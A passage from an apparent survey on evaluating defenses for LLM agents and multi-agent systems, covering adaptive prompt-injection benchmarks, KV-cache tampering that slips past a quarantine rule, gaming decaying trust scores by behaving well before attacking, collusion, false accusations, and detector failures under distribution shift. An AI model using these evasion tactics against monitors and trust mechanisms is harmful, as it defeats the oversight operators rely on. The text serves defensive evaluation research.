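Each of the benchmark's 21 scenarios gives a defending model a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to customers, and lets an attacking model write one of the defender's inputs. A program checks the output for a specific violation. After each failure, the attacker sees the defender's response and the checker's feedback, then tries again, up to 15 times. The defender starts afresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 attack runs. The results cover only single agents, and the defenders had no real tools. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the attacker had succeeded by each round.

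| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

(For its presentation at ICML 2026, Jain and colleagues' abstract gave 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. The figures above come from the revised paper.)

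All three models would have looked almost perfectly safe if the test had counted only the first round. The curve was still rising at round 15, so 11.4% is not an upper limit. The ranking also depends on the number of rounds. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 at ten rounds and slightly worse at 15, although the difference at 15 is well within chance.

Repeated attempts would raise the attack success rate (ASR) even if the attacker learned nothing from them. To separate the effect of learning from that of repetition, Jain and colleagues gave two versions of the attacker 15 attempts each on three of the scenarios. The version that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's responses succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, and the version without this information succeeded in none.

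Attack success also depends on the attacker's model. Across all defenders, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of its attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. An evaluator using only GPT-5.4 would have reported less than a third of the ASR that Opus 4.6 achieved. Against each defender, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, though they used three times as many runs.

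Evaluations should also include human attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time. Language models also sometimes refuse to write attacks, which makes them weaker attackers for reasons unrelated to the defense.

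The evaluator also has to decide what the system retains between attempts. In a separate experiment with the same attacker instructions, the ASR was 57% when the defender started afresh each time and 31% when it remembered earlier rounds. Similarly, if a failed attempt permanently lowers the researcher's trust score, 20 attempts in a row are much harder than 20 attempts on fresh copies. The test specification allows practice on copies, which suits an attacker who can install the same software. An attacker without a copy has to practice on the live system and risk quarantine, so results for that attacker need a separate curve.

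When the attacker can practice on a copy of the system, the curve should show the success rate of a single attack launched after practice, because the claim for the five-agent system sets an upper limit on that rate. Jain and colleagues instead plot the chance that at least one attempt has succeeded so far. For each practice budget, the evaluator should take the attack that the attacker would choose at that point and measure its attack success rate (ASR) in fresh runs.

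An attacker may be able to choose when to inject malicious text. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) grouped injections into an undefended agent by when they first appeared. In runs of four rounds, injections succeeded 61% of the time if they appeared in the first round, 15% in the second and 6% in the third. An evaluator who always plants the malicious text late in the run never tests the attacker's best opportunity.

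### Checking the attacker and holding back tasks

A low attack success rate is only informative if the attacker is competent. *Trident* (2026), which introduces a defense for tool-using agents, checks this well by running an automated search for injection templates separately against each defense and against an undefended agent. On the undefended agent, the search's best template succeeded in 80.0% of runs, about as often as the strongest handwritten fixed attack (79.6%). The same search's low success rate against Trident is therefore not due to a general inability to find working attacks.

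Holding back tasks also protects against mistaking a lucky attack for a good one. The search in *Trident* ran for ten rounds, produced three new templates per round, and tried each template on eight cases. If all 30 templates had a true ASR of 10%, there would still be a 69% chance that at least one would succeed in three or more of its eight cases, giving it a measured ASR of 38% or higher. Running the best template on new cases gives an estimate that isn't inflated by this selection.

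*Trident* scored the best template on 90 cases, 60 of which the search had never used. This is much better than scoring it only on the search cases, but a score on the 60 alone would best measure how well the template works on new cases.

An attacker can be allowed to practice on held-out tasks. In the five-agent specification, it gets 20 practice attempts on each scored task. The evaluator uses the development tasks to build the attacker, including its search program, instructions and opening moves. Jain and colleagues keep ten development scenarios separate from the 21 scored ones for the same purpose.

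### A multi-agent defense that missed every malicious state

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tests a system in which each specialist agent holds part of the evidence for a question. Each specialist sends a coordinator a short written statement and its KV cache, the internal numbers that a language model stores as it reads. Sending both gave better answers than sending text alone, but reading the statement can't reveal whether somebody has altered the cache.

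The main defense was a quarantine rule that removes at most one specialist, if the magnitude of its internal state is more than 1.25 times its peers' median. The test used 65 questions and a group of Qwen3-4B agents, one of which was malicious. Without an attack, the group answered 32.3% of the questions correctly.

| Attack on the internal state | Malicious states rejected | Correct answers with quarantine |
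|---|---|---|
| Replace it with random numbers | 65 of 65 | 33.8% |
| Multiply it by eight | 65 of 65 | 38.5% |
| Random changes at normal magnitude | 0 of 65 | 35.4% |
| Optimized changes at normal magnitude | 0 of 65 | 7.7% |

The first two attacks do not adapt to the defense, and without the quarantine they reduced accuracy to zero. The defense looks perfect against them, and it never removed an honest specialist. The other two attacks keep the magnitude within the normal range, which is enough to avoid every rejection. One makes random changes, which did no damage once they were small enough to go unnoticed. The other is optimized, and it ruined most of the answers. A test that reported only the rejection rate would have given these two attacks the same result.

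Brito and Baquero then trained a detector to recognize malicious states. The detector raised accuracy from 12.3% to 16.9% against an optimized attack that ignored it. When the attacker also optimized against the detector, it rejected none of the 65 malicious states and accuracy was 9.2%, slightly worse than the 10.8% from removing specialists at random at the same rate.

These optimized attacks require the attacker to run the coordinator's model, compute gradients through it and prepare a separate attack for each question. When Brito and Baquero reused changes optimized for other questions, the quarantine still missed them, but accuracy stayed at 24.6% or higher. The failure therefore matters most where the attacker can obtain the weights, for instance because the backbone is an open-weight model. The experiment is small, but the result was similar in a version with 100 questions from another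 benchmark, where accuracy fell from 47.0% to 16.0% and the quarantine rejected no malicious states.

A cryptographic check performed better on the narrower task of detecting tampering in transit. Each specialist's state carries a code that depends on the state's contents, its sender and the session, and the coordinator verifies this code. In a replay of recorded runs, the check accepted all 774 honest states and rejected all 295 altered ones. The replay used recorded identities and metadata because the original runs hadn't saved the full states, but the check also caught every change in separate tests on full data. Because the check doesn't depend on what an attack looks like, an attacker can't evade it by keeping magnitudes normal, although a malicious specialist can still attach a valid code to its own harmful state.

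### Defenses that held up better

Some single-agent defenses have lost only part of their protection under adaptive attack. In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) use a small trained model to pick out the parts of each web page or email that the user's task needs. They tested this defense with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 prompt injection cases. The attack success rate was 3.61% with the benchmark's own attacks, 8.26% after automated rewriting, and 12.11% with a handwritten attack that claims the outside sources can be trusted. The share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 46.2% with the benchmark's own attacks to about 39% after rewriting and about 38% with the handwritten attack.

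Without the defense, the original attacks had a success rate of 50.19%. The adaptive attacks might succeed even more often against an undefended agent, in which case ATrust helps more than this comparison suggests. However, one handwritten sentence did more damage than the automated search, and people who spent longer on the problem might well find a stronger attack.

Trident divides an agent's work among three language models. One plans actions and never reads untrusted text, another reads untrusted text but has no permissions, and the third writes the security rules using only trusted information. Ordinary code checks each model's output. With GPT-4.1, the automated search reached an attack success rate of 6.3%, compared with 6.7% for the strongest fixed attack. The most successful attack designed specifically against Trident reached 10.0%.

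Those rates assume that the user approves every request. If the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's action, the ASR is 0%. With a real user, it would probably be somewhere in between. *Trident* also tested an attack designed to wear the user down with approval requests, but the number of requests hardly changed (0.92 per run, compared with 0.91 under the fixed attacks).

Trident also has a machine-checked proof of a limit on how much untrusted text can affect the agent, whatever the attack. If the planner may receive β bits of answers about untrusted data and σ bits of feedback, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) observable sequences of events. The experiments didn't cap β or σ, and a typical run used 19 to 26 bits of answers and 5 to 10 bits of feedback. Even the low end of those ranges, 24 bits in total, allows more than 16 million sequences, so in practice the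 protection came mainly from the permissions and the user's review.

A version of Trident with a coordinator and several expert agents had an attack success rate of 1.1% in 90 attacked runs, compared with 36.7% for the same team without the defense. This test used only one fixed style of injection, so the evidence on how Trident handles adaptive attacks still comes only from single-agent tests.

PIPETTE trains an agent on a deliberately varied set of attacks. On AgentDojo, another prompt injection benchmark, attacks against three models trained this way succeeded 0% to 10% of the time. The attackers revised their injections for each task, which can take hundreds of attempts. Wen and colleagues also report that AGENTSYS resisted adaptive attackers. Its isolated worker agents read outside data and pass back only values in a fixed format. With this isolation alone, attacks succeeded 2.19% of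 the time.

Trident, AGENTSYS and ATrust all restrict what outside text can reach, instead of relying on a detector to recognize an attack. This seems more promising than most of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. But the developers of all three also chose the adaptive attacks used to test them. The developers of Data Sentinel, one of the 12, did the same and reported almost no missed attacks, yet Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case. Tests by an independent attacker with a larger budget would provide stronger evidence.

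A modest defense can help against some attacks. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending model to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 in 270 runs. They fell from 13 to 0 in the 45 runs where the attacker forged reviewers' scores, but when the attacker tried to extract a password, 18 attacks succeeded with or without the paragraph.

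### How long a trust score takes to exclude an agent

An attacker who knows that a system uses trust scores can behave well first and attack later. Under Jamshidi's rule, an agent's trust after each round is λ times its previous trust plus (1 − λ) times its score for that round. Suppose λ is 0.9, a compliant round scores 1, a harmful round scores 0, each agent starts with a trust of 0.5, and the system excludes any agent whose trust falls below 0.5.

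After 20 compliant rounds: 1 − 0.5 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.939
After 5 harmful rounds: 0.939 × 0.9⁵ = 0.555
After 6 harmful rounds: 0.939 × 0.9⁶ = 0.499

The agent therefore gets six harmful rounds before the system excludes it. If it had misbehaved from the start, its trust would have dropped to 0.45 and the system would have excluded it after one round. A fixed suite in which malicious agents attack immediately would therefore not reveal the delay. Waiting longer than 20 rounds gains the attacker at most one more harmful round, since even an agent with perfect trust falls below 0.5 after seven.

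An attacker that also knows the threshold can avoid exclusion altogether. After five harmful rounds, it can switch to the intermittent pattern from the earlier example, with two clean rounds before each harmful one.

A smaller λ makes the system discount past good behavior faster, which shortens the delay. It also makes the system more sensitive to mistakes by the checker, the program or model that scores each round. The last column below assumes that the checker wrongly scores an honest agent's round as harmful 5% of the time, independently in each round.

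| λ | Harmful rounds until exclusion, after 20 compliant ones | Honest agents with the same record excluded within the next 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 4 | About 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2 | About 5% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 64% |

Checkers often make the same mistake repeatedly, for example because an honest coder regularly discusses security flaws, so λ = 0.8 may be a worse compromise than it looks from these numbers. The rule treats four false verdicts in a row the same as four harmful rounds. Whatever the value of λ, the number of consecutive false verdicts an honest agent can survive is therefore no higher than the number of consecutive attacks a malicious agent can get away with.

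Harsher penalties also shorten the delay. If a harmful round scores −1 instead of 0, exclusion takes three rounds at λ = 0.9. The delay grows when the checker misses harmful rounds.

An attacker can also exploit a defense that updates trust infrequently. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* describes a version of its defense that sets trust using ten warm-up questions with known answers and then freezes it. An agent that answers those ten honestly keeps its influence for the rest of the run. Another version keeps updating trust, but only on a random 20% of questions. If a rule needed six bad results to exclude an agent, collecting them on that schedule would take 30 questions on average. The evaluator should therefore vary how long the malicious agent behaves well before it attacks.

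### Collusion and false accusation

Several malicious agents can do things that one agent can't, so the evaluator should test attacks by several agents as separate conditions. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes two attacks that are particularly relevant to trust scores. In the first, the attacker uses a low-reputation agent to feed malicious content to a respected agent, whose recommendation others then accept. The respected agent is honest, so lowering its trust score penalizes the wrong agent. In the second, one malicious agent makes harmful recommendations and a malicious auditor confirms them. The matched control for this pair is two malicious agents that don't coordinate.

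For robust voting, the number of colluders can matter more than what they know. Suppose five agents each report an exchange rate, and the system discards the highest and lowest values and averages the other three. If four honest agents report 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, a single malicious agent can only move the result between 0.91 and 0.92, even if it knows the rule and everyone's answers. If two of the five agents are malicious and both report 5.00, one of those values stays in the average. With honest reports of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, the result is 2.28. The evaluator should therefore test the system with as many malicious agents as the rule is designed to tolerate, and then with one more.

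Text is harder to protect than numbers because a rule that favors answers similar to the others may accept a long answer that matches the honest ones except for one changed account number. An adaptive test should let the attacker optimize for answers that stay close to the honest ones but change a detail that causes harm. Similarly, a test of a detector that looks for unusual communication patterns should include a malicious agent that sends the usual number of messages to the usual recipients.

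Brito and Baquero's quarantine rule limits how many specialists can be removed, and this limit matters when specialists collude. With two malicious specialists, removing at most one left many attacks in place, while removing two discarded about half of the evidence. When two specialists colluded by arguing for the same false answer, the group got only two fewer of 16 questions right than it did without an attack (25.0% versus 37.5%).

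An attacker can use false accusations to try to get an honest agent excluded. Under Li and colleagues' trust rule, one unsafe verdict can halve an agent's trust to 0.5, and two more false verdicts would lower it to 0.25, below the quarantine threshold. In the earlier weighted-vote example, the reviewer could outvote the planner and the coder together. A malicious reviewer with that much influence could remove the researcher in three votes without sending the coder any harmful instructions.

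Excluding an honest agent can do as much damage as corrupting it. In a separate experiment without any attack, Brito and Baquero removed specialists from groups that had answered correctly. In 10 of 21 cases, at least one specialist's removal made the answer wrong, presumably because no other agent held its part of the evidence. An agent with unique information is also more likely to look unusual to its peers, which makes it an easy target for an accuser.

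To test false accusation, the evaluator can instruct one juror to vote against a chosen honest agent while otherwise doing its job properly. The matched control replaces that juror with an honest one and keeps the tasks the same. The main results are the share of runs in which the system excludes the chosen agent, the number of votes this takes, and the share of user tasks completed afterward. The accuser should get the same knowledge levels and budget as any other attacker, because it may learn to accuse only when the other jurors are already unsure. The evaluator should also record how the system's trust in the accuser changes, because an accuser that can make false accusations without losing trust can keep trying until one succeeds.

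## Changing the tasks, attacks, environment and membership

A defense can fail when the system it protects changes, even if no attacker has studied it. For example, a company may give its coding agents legal documents to read, replace their search tool, or let a supplier's agent join the group. The defense still relies on thresholds and training data from before the change, so its earlier test results may not apply.

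Held-out testing measures this risk. The evaluator picks one category, such as a task domain, and excludes it when building and tuning the defense. They then freeze the defense and test it on that category. With five domains, this takes five rounds, each leaving out a different domain. The worst result matters as much as the average, because the operator's next domain may be hard.

Splitting the cases at random is a weaker test because close variants of one task can end up in both the training and test data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) cites an earlier detector study in which random splits raised the area under the curve (AUC) by up to 25.8 percentage points compared with splits that kept tasks separate. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random malicious case as more suspicious than a random honest one,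 so guessing gives 50%.

| Shift | Held-out design | What stays fixed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task domain | Tune on all domains but one, then test on that one | Agents, tools, attacks | Honest agents lose trust, or attacks succeed more often than in familiar domains |
| New attack type | Leave one attack type out of training and tuning | Tasks, agents, number of malicious agents | The ASR for that type is close to the undefended rate |
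| New share of malicious cases | Tune at one share, then test at several, including zero | Thresholds, kinds of honest and malicious case | Most alarms are false |
| New topology | Leave one topology out | Roles, tasks, number of agents, the malicious agent's role | Attacks spread further, or the defense cuts a link that the task needs |
| Changed tools or interfaces | Rename or replace tools that the training data included | Tasks, and what the tools can do | The defense flags ordinary calls or misses malicious ones |
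| Stale shared memory | Start with entries that used to be correct | Tasks, agents, tools, no attack | Agents act on old facts, or the agent that corrects them loses trust |
| Agents joining or leaving | Tune with a fixed group, then add and remove agents at set rounds | Tasks, defense rules, attacker's budget | A newcomer has too much influence, or a former member's permissions still work |

In practice, changes often happen together. Moving to legal work, for example, brings new tools and a new writing style along with new tasks. The evaluator can change one thing at a time to find which change causes a failure, then test the combination that the operator expects.

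### Defenses in unfamiliar systems

ACIArena includes one of the clearest examples of a defense that helps against some attacks but makes another worse. An and colleagues tested six defenses on coding tasks in three systems: MetaGPT (five agents), AutoGen (two) and AgentVerse (four). They don't name the backbone model for these runs. It was probably GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-7B, which they use in their main benchmark, but the undefended rates differ from those published for GPT-4o-mini.

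The table shows results for three of the six defenses, in percent. The first defense repeats the user's task in the prompt. G-Safeguard is a detector trained on labeled examples of honest and malicious agents, and it cuts the links of agents it flags. ACI-Sentinel, An and colleagues' own defense, trims each agent's output to the passages needed for the user's task.

| System and defense | Benign utility | Hijacking ASR | Disruption ASR | Exfiltration ASR |
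|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, none | 57.8 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 60.4 |
| MetaGPT, repeated task | 51.1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 71.6 |
| MetaGPT, G-Safeguard | 31.1 | 46.4 | 92.9 | 42.9 |
| MetaGPT, ACI-Sentinel | 44.4 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| AutoGen, none | 57.8 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 54.0 |
| AutoGen, repeated task | 66.7 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| AutoGen, G-Safeguard | 40.0 | 67.2 | 96.4 | 34.0 |
| AutoGen, ACI-Sentinel | 52.2 | 8.1 | 82.9 | 0.2 |
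| AgentVerse, none | 60.0 | 50.3 | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| AgentVerse, repeated task | 66.7 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 58.0 |
| AgentVerse, G-Safeguard | 46.7 | 33.1 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| AgentVerse, ACI-Sentinel | 62.2 | 11.7 | 73.8 | 9.1 |

On MetaGPT, repeating the task cut the attack success rate for hijacking from 79.44% to 10.00% and stopped disruption completely, but the rate for exfiltration rose from 60.44% to 71.56%. An evaluator who chose a defense using only hijacking and disruption would have judged this one effective. Holding exfiltration out of the tuning and then testing on it would have revealed the problem.

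An and colleagues argue that exfiltration attacks hide their goal inside the legitimate task, so repeating the task also reinforces the hidden goal, and later agents pass it on. But leaks did not rise in all three systems, as this explanation alone would suggest. They rose on AutoGen but fell slightly on AgentVerse.

Another possibility is that repeating the task helps the system finish the user's work, including the part that carries the secret. Consistent with this, the share of user tasks completed under exfiltration attacks rose by about seven points on both MetaGPT and AutoGen, where leaks increased, and by less than one point on AgentVerse, where they didn't. Three systems are too few to confirm this explanation, but counting leaks only in runs where the system completed the task would test it. If repeating the task no longer increased leaks in those runs, the extra leaks would come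 from the extra completed work.

G-Safeguard lowered the ASR for hijacking and exfiltration in all three systems, but it also reduced benign utility by 13 to 27 points, and disruption attacks succeeded more often on MetaGPT and AgentVerse. An and colleagues say G-Safeguard's designers assumed a simpler setting, in which all agents have the same profile and the group decides by majority vote.

Results from a more familiar setting support this explanation. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran G-Safeguard, with no attack present, on groups that answer multiple-choice questions by majority vote. Accuracy stayed within two points of the undefended groups. A voting group can lose a member and still answer, but MetaGPT has only one engineer. Cutting off the only agent in a role can stop the task, which is the goal of a disruption attack.

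The tasks changed along with the structure, which weakens the comparison. A cleaner test would run G-Safeguard on the same coding tasks in ACIArena's Self-Consistency system, whose agents answer independently, and compare the utility loss with MetaGPT's.

ACI-Sentinel did best overall, but it too failed to generalize to every combination. Disruption on AgentVerse rose from 60.4% to 73.8% when it was used. With a more conventional text detector, hijacking on MetaGPT rose to 91.1% and benign utility fell to 25.6%. An and colleagues suggest that malicious messages between agents look less suspicious than the injected instructions these detectors were trained on.

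### Detecting attacks that were not in the training data

Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection, then tested it on a held-out attack type that plants false records in agents' memories. They used GPT-4o-mini agents and four topologies. G-Safeguard's AUC was 60% to 64%, compared with 94% to 96% for the same memory attacks in their main results.

Each group had eight agents, three of them malicious, and G-Safeguard always flagged three. The published AUC values are consistent with being calculated from those three flags in 60 conversations. If they were calculated this way, G-Safeguard caught an average of about 2.8 of the three malicious agents in the main results, but only 1.5 to 1.7 when the attack type was new. Picking three agents at random would catch 1.1 on average.

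BlindGuard, the detector that Miao and colleagues propose, is trained without any examples of attacks. It turns each agent's message into a vector and learns from normal conversations, adding random noise to some of the vectors to stand in for malicious agents. It then treats an agent as suspicious if its vector differs from the rest of the group's. On the memory attacks, BlindGuard had an AUC of 73% to 79%, about the same as in the main results, so it is more consistent than G-Safeguard. At that AUC, however, it still misses roughly one of the three malicious agents and cuts off about one honest agent per conversation.

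Later detectors of this kind do much better:

- XG-Guard, which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, also examines individual words, because an attack may occupy only a few words of a long message. A single trained model had an AUC of 87% to 99.6% across six attack datasets and four topologies. (The paper says that AUC always exceeded 90%, but two of the 24 results are slightly lower.)
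- SAIGuard, from Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, estimates how a message would affect the whole group before delivering it, then blocks or regenerates the message if the predicted effect is unusual. Averaged over four attack types, the ASR was 5.4%, compared with 16.5% for XG-Guard and 34.6% with no defense. Task accuracy was also higher, at 90% compared with 80% and 64%.

These results are good evidence of transfer to new attacks, since both detectors trained only on normal conversations. New honest behavior remains a problem. SAIGuard sets its alarm threshold from its reconstruction errors on normal messages. If the agents move from answering quiz questions to reviewing contracts, ordinary messages may be harder to reconstruct and trigger false alarms. The evaluator should therefore hold out a task domain as well as an attack type, and count false alarms in the new domain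 when there is no attack.

For single agents, *AgentShield* (2026) places fake tools and fake credentials within the agent's reach. No legitimate task needs them, so using one suggests that the agent is compromised. This method does not require recognizing attack text. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.997 in languages missing from its training data and nearly as high with new models. A test on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, was less informative because current models refused nearly all of its attacks, which left few compromised agents to detect.

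### New benchmarks and new tools

A detector that does well on one benchmark can do poorly on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic single-agent traces, and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo. Their AUC was 47% to 52%, no better than guessing. One of these detectors had reached 99.6% when trained and tested within AgentDojo.

Abbasi and colleagues found that superficial features, such as fixed attack phrases or the templates that generated the traces, can separate honest from malicious cases within each benchmark, so a detector may learn features specific to the dataset. However, moving between the two benchmarks changes the tools, attacks, agents and definition of a successful attack at once, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. About 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo traces also come from one version of GPT-4o.

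AlignmentCheck, a monitor trained on neither benchmark, did much better, with an AUC of 93.0% on AgentDojo. It uses a language model to compare each action with the user's request and earlier actions, and to flag any that serve a different goal. Like AgentShield, it compares actions with something that doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, which may be why both transfer well.

To study new tools separately, Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage:

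tool coverage = test calls to tools that appeared in training / all test calls

Coverage is the share of tool calls that use tools included in the training data. If the training data includes the search tool and the code interpreter but not the mail tool, and the agents make 40 searches, run code 30 times and send 30 emails, coverage is 70%. Hiding some tool names at test time lowers coverage without changing the tasks or attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues did this, the ranking of the detectors changed at about 50% coverage and reversed below that. An evaluation with only familiar tools could therefore lead an operator to choose the wrong detector.

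The reversal was partly due to how one detector represents unfamiliar tools. It uses a single "unknown" symbol for all of them. The training data contained only familiar tools, so training never adjusted the numbers representing this symbol, and they remained arbitrary. Randomly replacing 20% of tool names with "unknown" during training removed this detector's contribution to the reversal.

These detectors performed almost as well on held-out tasks when the tools stayed the same. An evaluator who tests new tasks only with the old tools may wrongly conclude that a detector is ready for a new department with its own software. To test a tool change in a multi-agent system, the evaluator could rename the researcher's search tool without changing its function. A permission check that refers to the old name might then block legitimate searches or let the renamed tool run unrestricted.

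### When malicious cases are rare

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falls when attacks are rare, as in the earlier T-Guard example:

precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of cases that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Take a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%:

Half of cases malicious: 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 98%
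1% of cases malicious: 0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 31%

If each alarm lowers the sender's trust score, honest agents receive more than two thirds of the penalties in the second situation. Raising precision to 90% without losing any detections would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, one-twentieth of the detector's rate.

Published tests rarely show how a detector's precision changes with the share of attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of agent detectors and found that malicious or anomalous cases made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the 11 varied that share. In their experiments, a detector with a respectable AUC of 87.9% had a precision of only 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacked, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. AlignmentCheck transferred well, but with an open-weight backbone and its standard decision rule, it had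 a precision of 9.6% at the same attack rate.

The formula assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same when attacks become rarer, but they may not, because the honest cases can change too. Abbasi and colleagues changed only the proportion of honest sessions that look suspicious, and precision, originally 7.6%, ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. An operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its ordinary traffic, then calculate precision for several plausible attack rates.

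The number of malicious agents in each group also matters. In their main tests, BlindGuard and XG-Guard flag exactly three agents, and three are malicious. If only one were malicious, they would cut off two honest agents even with a perfect ranking. If four were malicious, at least one would go unflagged. If none were, all three exclusions would be wrong.

Miao and colleagues also tested a version of BlindGuard that flags any agent above a fixed suspicion threshold. Against memory attacks in a star topology, 15.7% of agents behaved maliciously or gave wrong answers after three rounds, compared with 9.3% when the detector flagged three agents. In a random topology, the figures were 15.0% and 8.7%. The chain and tree results hardly changed. Some of BlindGuard's reported protection therefore depends on knowing how many attackers there are. A better test would keep the threshold and vary the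 number of malicious agents from zero to four.

### New topologies and larger groups

Testing a detector on a chain, a tree, a star and a random network measures transfer between topologies only if the detector wasn't trained on the topology being tested. For a leave-one-out test, the evaluator could train the detector on the first three and test it on the random network, then repeat with each of the others left out.

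The agents' roles have to stay the same when the topology changes, or a difference in attack success rate could come from either. An and colleagues tested an attack that makes agents block one another, using several combinations of topology and role prompts. Within one topology, the attack succeeded almost every time with some roles and hardly ever with others.

Group size can also shift, and the available results are encouraging. BlindGuard reduced the ASR after three rounds from 29.5% to 5.6% with 20 agents, and from 20.9% to 3.8% with 50. SAIGuard had a lower ASR than XG-Guard in every chain, tree and star that Shi and colleagues tested with 20, 50 or 80 agents. But a larger network of similar agents is a fairly mild change. G-Safeguard's results on MetaGPT suggest that evaluations should also test what happens when the defense cuts off the only agent with a particular tool.

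### Stale memory and long runs

An outdated entry in shared memory can cause harm even if no one has tampered with it. Suppose the five-agent system's memory holds last month's exchange rate. The researcher looks up the current rate and writes it down, but the checker that scores each agent compares new notes with memory and marks the correct rate as fabricated. With the values from the earlier trust example, this verdict lowers the researcher's trust score from 0.80 to 0.58, and the coder uses the old rate.

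To test this, the evaluator can run each task three times without an attack, once with current entries, once with stale entries, and once with empty memory. The stale entries should be ones that agents wrote during earlier runs. If the script is wrong only with stale memory, the agents trust old entries too much. If the script is right but the researcher loses trust, the fault is in the defense.

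Agents also cause distribution shift themselves during a long run. The researcher writes a note, the planner summarizes it, and the coder works from the summary. By the 50th task, the agents are reading mostly text that other agents wrote, but the screening model may have been tuned on short conversations that began with a user's request. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors compound over many steps and that memory can carry contaminated information into later sessions.

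Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) found in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* that malicious and honest messages become harder to tell apart as agents echo malicious content, and that this happens faster when more agents are connected. BlindGuard's scoring rule suggests one reason. It looks for agents that differ from the group, so once most of the group repeats the attacker's answer, the last honest agent can look like the attacker.

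A short test can therefore make a group of agents look much safer than it would after more rounds. Miao and colleagues ran prompt injection against Qwen3-8B agents in a random topology. Without a defense, the ASR rose from 40.7% after one round to 75.3% after three. With BlindGuard, it rose less, from 29.0% to 46.0%.

A defense also changes the conversations it later judges. Each quarantine replaces an experienced agent with one that has an empty memory, and each blocked note is missing from later discussions. Recordings of an undefended system don't contain these changes, so a detector's scores on them may not hold once it starts intervening.

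An evaluator can measure this kind of shift by letting the system do ordinary work and saving its complete state after 1, 10 and 50 tasks. From each saved state, the evaluator runs the same new task with and without the same attack. A rising ASR or false-alarm rate means the defense gets worse as the run goes on. Repeating the attack from the 50-task state with shared memory cleared shows whether the memory is responsible.

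### Agents that join and leave

Membership is the least tested of these shifts. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 keep the same agents throughout, and the other two have a single administrator. Most benchmarks therefore start after the system has decided which agents to admit and trust. They offer little evidence about open networks and marketplaces, where agents from different organizations can meet, work together and leave.

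Yang and colleagues recommend using independently managed agents to test the whole sequence from finding an agent to removing it. Two of the works they review each cover only part of this sequence. A2ASecBench tests attacks on the stages of the protocols that agents use to communicate, and *When Child Inherits* considers the stored information and authority that a newly created agent takes over from its creator.

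Changing membership can invalidate a guarantee that depends on the share of malicious agents. The classical bound requires fewer than one-third of agents to be malicious, so a group of seven can tolerate two. If the attacker adds another malicious agent, three of eight are malicious and the guarantee fails. It also fails, without any action by the attacker, if an honest agent leaves or is quarantined after a false alarm, because two of the remaining six are then malicious.

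Trust scores have a similar problem if an excluded agent can return under a new name. Suppose the earlier trust rule uses λ = 0.9, scores each harmful round 0, and excludes agents whose trust falls below 0.5. A newcomer that starts with full trust can act harmfully for seven rounds before it is excluded, and for seven more if it returns under a new name. Starting newcomers at 0.5 cuts this to one harmful round per identity.

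The lower starting score has a cost for honest newcomers. A single false alarm in either of the first two rounds is enough to exclude them:

False alarm in round 1: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
Clean round 1, false alarm in round 2: 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495

If false alarms occur independently in 2% of rounds, about 4% of honest newcomers are excluded almost immediately. An operator could make new identities more expensive by requiring a verified organization behind each new agent, but this only helps if an attacker can't easily register more organizations. The attacker budget should therefore include the number of identities as well as the number of attempts.

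For the five-agent system, the evaluator could keep the tasks and defense fixed and replace the reviewer halfway through each run. The replacement would be an honest agent in some runs, a malicious agent in others, and a previously excluded agent with a new name in the rest. The runs with honest replacements are the matched control, because any change of reviewer may interrupt the work. The important results are the ASR after the replacement, the number of harmful rounds per identity, and the share of honest replacements that the system rejects or excludes.

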